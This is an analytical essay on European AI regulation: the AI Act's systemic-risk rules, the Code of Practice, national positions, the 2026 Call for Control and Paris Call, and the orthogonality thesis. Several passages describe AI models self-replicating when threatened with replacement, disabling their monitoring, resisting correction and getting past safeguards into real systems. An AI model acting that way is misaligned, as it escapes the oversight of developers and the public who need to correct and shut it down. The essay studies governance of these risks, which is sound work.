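The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, and two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which classified AI by its use. The Act would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Uses that could seriously harm people, in hiring, credit, policing or border control, would count as high-risk and carry strict duties. Chatbots and deepfakes would have to be recognisable as such, and nearly all other uses would face no new rules.

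The proposed Act, published two years after the guidelines, included a ban on scoring citizens, one of Metzinger's red lines. It did not ban autonomous weapons, because the Act does not cover military systems. A ban on AI that people cannot control never returned, though the makers of high-risk systems must let a person intervene, for instance with a stop button. This requirement was about as close as the proposal came to Parliament's demand for control at all times.

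Grading by use works well against discrimination. Suppose a software company builds a program that ranks job applicants, using a language model from another company. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the software company would have had to check its data, keep records and let a person overrule the ranking. But the company that trained the language model would have had no obligations, because it had not designed the model for hiring or any other listed purpose. The proposal did not address dangers that come from what a model can do, such as writing malicious code or misleading its testers.

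### General-purpose models, Vestager and von der Leyen

The member governments in the Council began working on this gap before most people had heard of language models. Slovenia, which chaired the talks in late 2021, added an article on general-purpose systems, mainly to exempt them. France, which chaired the talks the following spring, proposed real duties. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared, the governments agreed that some of the high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose systems once the Commission had specified how.

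Parliament went further in its position of 14 June 2023, which included an article on foundation models. The article followed through on a promise that twelve members had made in response to the pause letter. It would have required the makers of these models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, but it did not list loss of control.

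Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, told the BBC that same month that a risk of extinction might exist but that its likelihood was "quite small". She said discrimination was the more pressing danger, for example when a bank uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage. Her ranking is defensible if the probability of extinction is small enough, but she gave no estimate. Her priorities matched those in the law as the Commission had written it in 2021.

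Three months later her superior, the Commission's president, sounded quite different. In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she told Parliament not to underestimate "the very real threats" and read out the one-sentence statement on extinction. She proposed an international panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the one that assesses climate research, to advise governments on AI's risks and benefits. But she asked for no changes to the AI Act and urged Parliament and the Council to adopt it quickly.

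The Italian news agency ANSA reported the speech neutrally and led with the proposed panel. Daniela Tafani's *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, posted on an Italian mailing list, introduced the passage on AI as a textbook case of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry had taken control of the thinking of the authority that was supposed to supervise it. But the industry lobby group DIGITALEUROPE disliked the passage too. In *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), its head, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who had been a member of the 2018 expert group, praised the president's plans for less bureaucracy and named one negative point, the "pessimistic portrayal of AI".

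The two reactions do not fully offset each other, because the few laboratories that build the largest models may want something different from the thousands of firms that DIGITALEUROPE represents. Still, anyone who thinks that "the industry" wrote von der Leyen's remarks has to explain why its main association in Brussels asked for something different.

### The paper of November 2023 and the December compromise

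By autumn 2023 the negotiators were close to a scheme with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Then, in a joint paper that circulated in mid-November, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a "model card" describing what each model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first, though governments could add them later if companies kept breaking the code.

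Their main argument, one of principle, was that risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology, so the law should regulate applications. The Commission had reasoned the same way in 2021, and the reasoning is sound for a hiring program, which harms nobody until an employer uses it. It fits loss of control badly, because a model that tends to resist correction will bring that tendency into every application built on it, and the firms that build those applications usually cannot inspect or retrain the model. The three governments could answer that a model does nothing until somebody runs it, but the first people to run it are its developers, whom the governments wanted to leave to their own codes of conduct.

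The talks nearly collapsed but ended in a deal on the night of 8 December, after three days of bargaining. Parliament secured binding duties for models, while the three governments secured a narrow scope for the heavy duties and a code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, the member states followed in May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

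### How the Act defines systemic risk

The compromise depends on a chain of definitions. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many different tasks, such as a large language model. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions under Article 3:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union's market, because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
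- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

Under the first condition, a model counts if it is close to the most advanced models available that year, whatever they can do. The condition sets no fixed threshold of danger. This lets the law keep up with progress, but a model that was alarming in 2025 could in principle drop out of the class once better ones appear.

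Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if suitable tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Because good tests are scarce, the law also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception.

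Article 55 sets out what the developer owes:

1. Test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce possible systemic risks in the Union.
3. Record serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

Neither article mentions loss of control. It appears in recital 110, which lists dangers that developers should have in mind. These include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The same list includes bias, disinformation and threats to democracy. The drafters credit "international approaches" with identifying these risks, so they did not present the worry as a European discovery.

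Judges and officials use a recital to interpret the articles, but it creates no duty of its own. This one is also much milder than Delvaux's draft. Eight years after that draft, it brought humanity's control over its machines back into a European text, this time among the reasons for a binding law, but it did not mention the survival of the species. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community.

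### Counting to 10^25

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can check roughly where it stands. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It needs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. That gives a common rule of thumb:

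training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta has published both figures for many of its models. The table shows the rule applied to the largest version of Llama 3.1 and the smallest version of Llama 2.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | about 3.8 × 10^25 | almost four times the threshold |
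| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | less than one hundredth of it |

The developer of the first model has to meet the duties of Article 55. To reach the threshold, Meta would have had to train the second model on about 238 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as it used. The second model's training compute also falls just short of 10^23 floating-point operations, the level above which the Commission, in guidelines of July 2025, generally treats a model that produces language as general-purpose.

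The threshold is useful because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. But compute is an imperfect guide to ability. A developer with better methods or cleaner data can build an equally capable model with less. Training compute also doesn't capture much of what a model gains when its users let it reason for longer before answering. And as computing gets cheaper, more models exceed the threshold. When the negotiators chose it, GPT-4 and perhaps one or two others were above it, and by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, so it can correct these defects if officials notice them in time.

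The Act has another gap that is harder to close by adjusting a number. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission reads the duties of Article 55 as covering a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run, but a company that never sells a model and uses it only in its own laboratory could dispute that reading. People who fear an AI takeover worry about the stage before release, and the agents that got into real organisations' computers in 2026 did so during tests.

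### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts had drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio, a leading signatory of the extinction statement, helped to write it as one of the chairs.

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Every developer who signs must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control covers risks that humans will lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The drafters mention misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal changes and power-seeking as possible sources. The third and fourth steps of the catastrophe argument thus appear in a document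 that European officials use to supervise companies.

Suppose tests show that a new model, when told that its operators will replace it, tries to copy itself to another server in three runs out of ten. Under the Code, the developer should already have defined which levels of such behaviour it considers acceptable. The developer compares the result with those levels, adds safeguards such as closer monitoring or tighter limits on what the model can reach, and tests again. If the risk is still unacceptable, it should not release the model. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, and normally also has outside experts evaluate the model. If the model did copy itself out of the company's systems, the developer would have five days to make a first report.

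The second sentence of that procedure is its weak point. The company decides what counts as acceptable, and nobody yet knows how to turn a result of three runs out of ten into a probability of disaster. The AI Office can object to a lax standard, but it would then need a better one.

The drafters also reversed the ranking that Vestager had given two years earlier. Early drafts of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every developer must assess. In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters moved it to a list of further risks to consider, and civil rights groups protested. Under the final version, developers must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four named dangers. The drafters could reply that other parts of the Act deal with discrimination in hiring, credit and policing, but not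 with loss of control.

Most of the large developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that the Code went beyond the Act. Mistral signed at once, despite its chief executive's scorn for warnings about extreme risks, and so agreed to check its most powerful models for signs that people might lose control of them. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by Article 55 and must convince the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

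### Von der Leyen's forecast

On 20 May 2025, while the experts were finishing the Code, von der Leyen told a conference on the Union's budget that officials planning the current budget had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. She used the new forecast to argue for a budget that could adapt faster and did not mention any danger, although in 2023 she had quoted the extinction statement to call for guardrails.

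The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the European Commission for the evidence behind a claim its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had made about AI. The Commission cited the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. In November 2025, dozens of scientists asked von der Leyen in an open letter to withdraw the claim, objecting that she had treated marketing as science.

The scientists were right about the sources. The president of the Commission has scientific advisers, and a forecast she means to base a budget on should rest on more than the hopes of people raising money. But a poorly sourced forecast can still be right, and this one has held up better than the evidence for it. The letter also shows how hard it is to sort people in this debate into sides. Scientists who think that companies exaggerate AI were attacking a Commission that planned to spend more on it,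 and the quarrel had nothing to do with whether the AI Act was too strict.

### Enforcement and amendment

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them, and it promised to help companies that had signed the Code comply. Since 2 August 2026 it can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, carry out its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

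Withdrawal, the strongest of these powers, shows that this is a product safety law. An official can stop the sale of a model in Europe, as with a faulty toaster, but the order does not cover copies people have already downloaded or a system the company runs for its own use on another continent.

The rules for high-risk uses have met more resistance. In the speech where she quoted the extinction statement, von der Leyen also promised to cut companies' reporting duties by a quarter and announced that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, would study Europe's competitiveness. In his report of September 2024, Draghi counted the Union's digital rules, including the AI Act, among the burdens on its firms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Under its proposal, they would apply by December 2027 at the latest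 for uses such as hiring and credit, and by August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Parliament and the member governments then adopted those dates in their own positions. The Commission's proposal left the definition of systemic risk and the duties in Article 55 unchanged.

The order of the original plan has therefore been reversed. In 2021 the Commission drafted a law about hiring, credit and policing that had no rule for powerful models. Five years later it could fine a company for neglecting the risk that people lose control of its model, while asking to give employers and banks more time to meet the rules that Vestager had put first. Critics who say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms could cite this as their best European example. But the Commission justified the delay by citing competitiveness and unfinished technical standards, and did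 not mention extinction.

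## The French, German and Italian governments

In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments tried to keep binding rules for the most powerful models out of the AI Act, although they had just signed a warning about those models. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the British summit on AI safety at the start of that month, refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". EU lawmakers later copied the second phrase into recital 110 of the Act. A government can consistently believe in a danger and still leave companies to deal with it, but it can also sign a warning because signing requires nothing of it. The three governments' actions at home offer some evidence about which explanation is right.

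### France before the Paris summit

Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician and member of parliament for President Emmanuel Macron's party, wrote the report behind France's first AI strategy, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (2018). He wanted the state to open up its data, pay young researchers better, and concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence. His chapter on ethics dealt with discrimination, autonomous weapons and algorithms that nobody can inspect. He proposed a corps of public experts with the power to audit algorithms. He was concerned with dangers that such auditors could find in programs already in use, such as bias in sorting students or patients, and his recommendations did not address superintelligence.

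The French government appointed a new AI Commission in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT appeared. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, chaired it, and its members included Yann LeCun and Arthur Mensch. Its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* (2024), advised against excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, and predicted neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth. The commission's main fear was that France would fall behind, so it asked for about €5 billion a year for five years. LeCun and Mensch both dismiss arguments about catastrophic risk, so the commission was unlikely to build a programme around them. But it also proposed a world organisation for AI, so its members did not think each country could manage the risks alone.

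Bouverot then became Macron's envoy for the AI summit that France would host in February 2025. She treated existential risk as one subject among several and wanted a broader agenda than Bletchley's, one that included jobs, energy and poorer countries' access to the technology. This was a reasonable aim for a meeting of a hundred countries, most of which will never train one of the most advanced models, but the organisers did not have to drop the subject that the earlier summits had begun with to achieve it.

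Ten days before the summit, France also founded INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. It is not a separate legal entity. Officials from the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it, and existing bodies such as the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computing institute Inria do the work. INESIA can test models and advise ministers, but it can't forbid a model's release.

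### What the 2025 statement left out

France, Germany and Italy signed the summit's final statement, as did 55 other states, including China and the Vatican. The text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, lists six priorities, among them narrowing digital divides, open and ethical AI, jobs, and sustainability. In its one short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commend the earlier summits, "note" the voluntary commitments companies made there, and promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They do not mention loss of control, misalignment or any catastrophe.

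The omission is more striking because the same governments had agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, nine months earlier, to work on thresholds for severe risks. These are the levels at which a model would become too dangerous without further safeguards. France, Germany and Italy were among the European signatories, The Next Web (2024) reported, and the risks included help with biological and chemical weapons. The ministers also mentioned models that might evade human oversight. CFG, a Brussels think tank, reminded governments before the Paris meeting of their promise to identify thresholds, but the Paris statement contains none.

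This was probably because France wanted a different kind of meeting. According to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment, and the Commission promised to mobilise €200 billion. The need for a text that everyone could sign does not explain it, because China and India had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included a sentence about control. The organisers did not lack material either, since Yoshua Bengio's team had finished its first international report on AI safety in time for the summit.

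The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", as DW reported. A British spokesperson said the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Macron responded by insisting on rules and a "framework of trust" (The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*).

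France did address human control over weapons. CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* mentions a French declaration from the same month on human responsibility for decisions to kill. The declaration is close to the Vatican's position, and both concern machines that obey orders. CeSIA also points out that neither EU law nor the law of any member state formally bans lethal autonomous weapons.

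### Germany's reports

German officials set the question of superintelligence aside early. In its 2018 AI strategy, the federal government committed itself to "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve particular practical problems, rather than "strong" AI that would equal or surpass human abilities across the board. The Bundestag's inquiry commission, made up of 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts, worked from 2018 to 2020 and produced a report of about 800 pages. The report also concentrated on practical systems, with chapters on health, work, the economy and the state, and treated superintelligence as speculation about a remote future. This was a sensible division of work in 2020, but it left parliament without its own analysis of the subject when general-purpose models arrived two years later.

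The German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and the government, published *Mensch und Maschine* on 20 March 2023, two days before the date on the pause letter. Julian Nida-Rümelin was one of its main authors, and it draws throughout on the digital humanists' idea of responsibility. The council asks whether each use of AI extends or reduces people's authorship of their own lives. A program that marks a suspicious shadow on an X-ray extends what a doctor can do. If the hospital then employs fewer doctors and those who remain stop looking at the images themselves, the same program reduces what doctors can do. The council applied this test to medicine, schools, public debate and public administration.

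It is a good test, and a machine that people could no longer stop would fail it, since nothing reduces human authorship more. But the council did not apply the test to that case. It reserved the term "strong AI" for a machine with mental states, insight and feelings, and denied that machines act for reasons. It therefore paid little attention to very capable systems without these qualities.

### The Merz government

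Friedrich Merz became Chancellor in May 2025 and created a digital ministry under Karsten Wildberger, a former business executive. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), Wildberger told the Bundestag about a young founder in Munich whose software makes production up to 20% more efficient. Her first customer was American, he said, because the legal framework in the United States was faster and simpler. Two months later he described AI as a new window of opportunity, "perhaps the last", for Germany to rejoin the world's leaders, according to the Bundesregierung's *Zur Zwischenbilanz des BMDS nach einem Jahr* (2026).

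Cybersecurity moved the government towards safety. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In France, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *IA et cybersécurité* (2026) described reactions ranging from panic to denial, and placed the model in the long contest between attackers and defenders. In June the US government blocked foreign access to such models. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt responded that Germany had to help shape the technology, or "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims" (DPA's *Minister* (2026)). At the G7 summit in France that month, Ursula von der Leyen asked Washington to share its best models, calling this a "mutual interest", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). At that point European leaders were more worried about lacking the most powerful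 AI than about anyone losing control of it.

Germany took its main practical step in the same weeks, when the National Security Council, which the Chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June to set up an AI safety and security institute. The institute is meant to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reported that Wildberger wanted "top expertise" and took the British institute as the model.

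The government formally announced the institute on 31 August, more than two years after Germany promised in Seoul to support such bodies. It began in Berlin as a "virtual" organisation drawing on two existing agencies, one for information security and one for telecoms, energy and other networks. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) points out that both agencies also enforce laws, so a developer may refuse to let the institute examine an unreleased model for fear that what it learns will reach a regulator. The government says the institute itself will have no regulatory role. Proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, in line with the £66 million the British institute receives.

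It is not settled whether the institute will study loss of control. Pralle and colleagues read the June decision as mainly about cybersecurity. Outside groups want the mandate to also cover loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Invest in Berlin, a site meant to attract investors, describes the two agencies as "increasingly" examining concerns about loss of control, and reports Dobrindt's view that AI has to stay controllable. The site is a weak source for a government mandate, but its account is consistent with what Merz signed three weeks after the announcement.

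Germany has also agreed to work with its neighbours' institutes. In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the two governments promise to share methods for evaluating models and to exchange staff expertise. In July 2026 the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) made a similar promise for INESIA and its German counterpart. That promise takes up three sentences under the heading of strengthening society, while digital sovereignty, AI and data centres take up four paragraphs under competitiveness.

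### Italy

Italy is the only one of the three countries where an authority has stopped a leading AI service. On 30 March 2023, eight days after the date on the pause letter, the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT sometimes produced false statements about people. Some people abroad mistook the order for a first response to the letter. OpenAI added notices, a way to object and an age check, and service resumed on 28 April.

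The authority is independent of the government, and Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called its order disproportionate. The episode is therefore poor evidence of the government's view of AI, though it shows how quickly a European state can remove a product from its market.

In September 2025 Italy adopted Law 132, the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU. It requires parents' consent before children under 14 use AI, makes harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and leaves court decisions to human judges. Doctors and other professionals must tell people when they use AI. The law also allows about €1 billion of investment in Italian technology companies. One article requires developers to respect human autonomy, prevent harm and ensure human oversight, much as the Commission's expert group had recommended in 2019. Parliament deliberately added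 no duties beyond those in the AI Act, so the law goes no further than the Act on models that might resist correction.

Control comes up more often in Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's public statements than in her law. She told the United Nations in September 2023 that technology must serve humanity and not the reverse, and called for "algorethics", Paolo Benanti's term. She was one of the few heads of government to attend the Bletchley summit in person, and she invited Pope Francis to the G7 summit she hosted in 2024. She often says that people must remain at the centre of AI and in charge of it, and her most concrete worry is that it will replace educated workers. For Benanti, control means that a person makes the decision and answers for it, which a leader can demand without believing that a machine might take over the decision.

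### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister and Finland's president published a short appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the text and the original signatories. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around safeguards and into real computer systems. They asked for three things:

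- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another, and make expertise available to every region.
- UN members should consider an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

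Merz and von der Leyen signed at the launch, but Macron and Meloni did not. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), puts the total at 22 leaders from 20 countries, including two Finns and von der Leyen, who represents no single country. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission.

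Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called France the great absentee from the Call, but added that a missing signature is not the same as opposition. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, had not commented two days after the launch. France's name did appear in reports some days later, and in November the French presidency listed the Call among the efforts its own declaration built on.

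Merz's signature is significant, though the text is brief, because a mandatory test before deployment regulates the technology itself, which Germany had opposed in November 2023. Merz could support the test and still back Wildberger's campaign for lighter regulation, because it would apply to a few developers, most of them American, and not to the Munich founder, who sells factory software. In effect, Germany now favours stricter treatment of frontier models and looser treatment of ordinary applications. Acting on this would reverse its earlier position.

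### The Paris Call

Macron convened his own meeting on 9 November 2026, which about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers attended in Paris or by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In it, governments and companies promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

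The declaration, which the French president had sought, uses the vocabulary of AI safety research. Its wording ties loss of control to autonomy and misalignment, so it covers systems that escape correction but not the slow decline of human influence. The signatories do not mention extinction, and the worst outcomes they describe are "large-scale damages" and "cascading systemic risks".

The table sets the five international texts side by side.

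| Text | What it contains about control | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Models that might evade human oversight | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Nothing | Signed | Signed | Signed |
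| Call for Control, September 2026 | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Not at launch | Signed | Not at launch |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "Model misalignment, including loss of control" | Signed | Not on the list | Not on the list |

These governments had therefore acknowledged loss of control before autumn 2026, at Bletchley and Seoul. They then left it out of the Paris text, the only one that France drafted as host. The change between February 2025 and November 2026 was mostly France's return to language it had already accepted.

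The number of signatories depends on the date of the list. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The later list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Japanese firm Sakana AI no longer appears, which leaves nine companies. Britain, which had refused to sign the 2025 statement partly because it neglected security, signed this one.

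Neither Germany nor Italy is on either list, although one company from each country is: Black Forest Labs from Freiburg and Domyn from Milan. Germany's absence probably does not reflect disagreement about the danger, since Merz had signed the September text. Italy's position is less clear, because its government signed three general statements between 2023 and 2025 but had signed neither of the 2026 texts when they appeared.

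The wording also varied slightly. In Canada's version, participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch government's version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification", meaning ways to check that others keep their promises, without which no state can rely on a rival's restraint.

### What the Paris Call obliges anyone to do

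The Paris Call is a political declaration with no legal force. Some of its promises are much firmer than others, and most are qualified.

| Who promises | What they promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results | No deadline or budget |
| Everyone | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Has an effect only where such standards exist |
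| Developers | Disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No required level of detail |
| Developers | Support testing by qualified outsiders | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Developers | Have mechanisms to shut models down, including in training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Governments | Give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Only for concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
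| Everyone | Share information on serious incidents | The signatories "recognize the value" of this and will explore whether a new mechanism would help |

The shutdown promise goes furthest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral undertake to be able to stop a model even while they are training it, and the AI Act is weakest on models that a company has not yet released. But the promise applies only where the developer controls the model's operation. This excludes the hardest cases, in which a model has copied itself to someone else's server or thousands of people have downloaded it. Mistral, whose chief executive had dismissed warnings about extreme risks in February, publishes many of its models for anyone to download.

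Suppose a developer finds during training that a model tries to disable its monitoring in some tests. Under the Paris Call, the developer should disclose the risk and be able to halt the training run, but does not have to halt it. The Call does not specify how often a model may behave this way before work must stop, although ministers had promised in Seoul two and a half years earlier to identify such thresholds.

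CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also stresses that it sets no shared risk limits, and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions. The criticism is fair, because the agreement does not specify when a company must stop, and the absence of Google, Meta and every Chinese laboratory leaves out several of the developers most likely to reach a dangerous level first.

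The Paris text describes the danger more precisely than the September Call but proposes weaker remedies. "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" has become outside testing where appropriate, and a possible international institution has become a question of whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". The most obvious reason is that the companies took part. In September, political leaders asked others to accept tests, which required little of the leaders themselves, whereas the November signatories included some of those who would have to pay for the tests. Supporters of the Paris Call can reasonably answer that a modest commitment from OpenAI and Anthropic is worth more than a strict demand that neither has accepted. That depends on whether anyone checks that the commitment is kept, and the signatories did not appoint anyone to do so.

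### "Real risks" and sovereign AI

Macron described the purpose of the meeting in a post that day. "As we have already seen, this poses real risks to our collective security," he wrote of AI's rapid progress (translation from Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, 2026). He listed three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, faster alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

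The words "already seen" suggest that Macron was thinking of past events rather than a forecast, and they do not show that he accepts the argument about a takeover. Open Magazine reports that on the same day France accused Iran of a cyberattack on the refrigeration systems of about 700 shops, and "collective security" is a natural phrase for dangers of that kind. Macron did not use the terms "loss of control" or "misalignment" in his post, though both appear in the declaration he had just signed. Still, calling the risks real is a change for a president whose summit had passed over them 21 months earlier.

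His other policy has not changed. On 2 December the French presidency published a second Paris call, this one on European technological leadership and competitiveness. The web page, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (Élysée, 2026), links to the launch of EFAI, a public-private initiative for "sovereign" European AI research. EFAI is evidently the European Frontier AI initiative that France and Germany praised in July, when they promised it computing power, talent and investment.

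There is a safety argument for building such models in Europe. The American restrictions of June 2026 showed that a government without a frontier laboratory may be unable to examine the systems it fears, and researchers who build models learn things about them that outside testers miss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing is an argument against building them. If the initiative succeeded, the new French and German institutes would also be in the awkward position of judging the dangers of a model that their own governments had helped to pay for.

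## Whether danger requires a machine that understands

The governments that signed the Paris Call promised to watch for loss of control, but they did not have to settle whether a machine must understand anything before people can lose control of it. Philosophers disagree about that question more than about any other part of the catastrophe argument.

One side argues that a takeover requires an adversary who wants to take over, and that wanting something requires understanding, consciousness or a will. In this view, machines have none of these, so the only adversaries are the people who use them. Floridi, Ganascia, Nida-Rümelin and, in his early work, Gabriel all rely on some version of this reasoning. LeCun does not, since he expects machines to surpass people and trusts engineers to design them well.

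The other side judges a machine by its effects. On this view, a system pursues a goal if it picks actions that bring about a certain result in many different circumstances and finds another way when something blocks the first. If people are in the way, it will work around them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal" about conscious experience, and adds in a note that it seems irrelevant to the book whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. In *The Problem*, a statement by an American institute that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) likewise claim only that such a machine would very probably show goal-oriented behaviour.

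Both sides can use the example of a heat-seeking missile. It can follow a plane through every turn and endanger the pilot without understanding what a plane is. But the pilot may escape by dropping flares, because the missile cannot tell a flare from an engine. Machines without understanding have usually had weaknesses that people could exploit, and how dangerous they become depends largely on whether they keep those weaknesses as they improve.

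### The orthogonality thesis

Anyone who argues from effects needs a reason to think that a very able machine might have a goal no sensible person would choose. Bostrom provides one in his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and goals are the two axes of a graph, a possible agent exists at almost every point.

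The thesis is easiest to see in decision theory, which much of AI research takes as its model of rational choice. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is used to estimate probabilities and think of good actions, while the utilities define the goal. Suppose a planner estimates that draining a marsh gives a 90% chance of a working paperclip factory and a 5% chance that the marsh's birds survive, while leaving the marsh alone gives 0% and 95%. If the planner assigns a utility of 1 to the factory and 0 to the birds, it drains the marsh, because the expected utility is 0.9 rather than 0. If it assigns 1 to the birds and 0 to the factory, it leaves the marsh alone, because the expected utility is 0.95 rather than 0.05. Both cases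 use the same estimates and arithmetic, and a more intelligent planner would only make better estimates.

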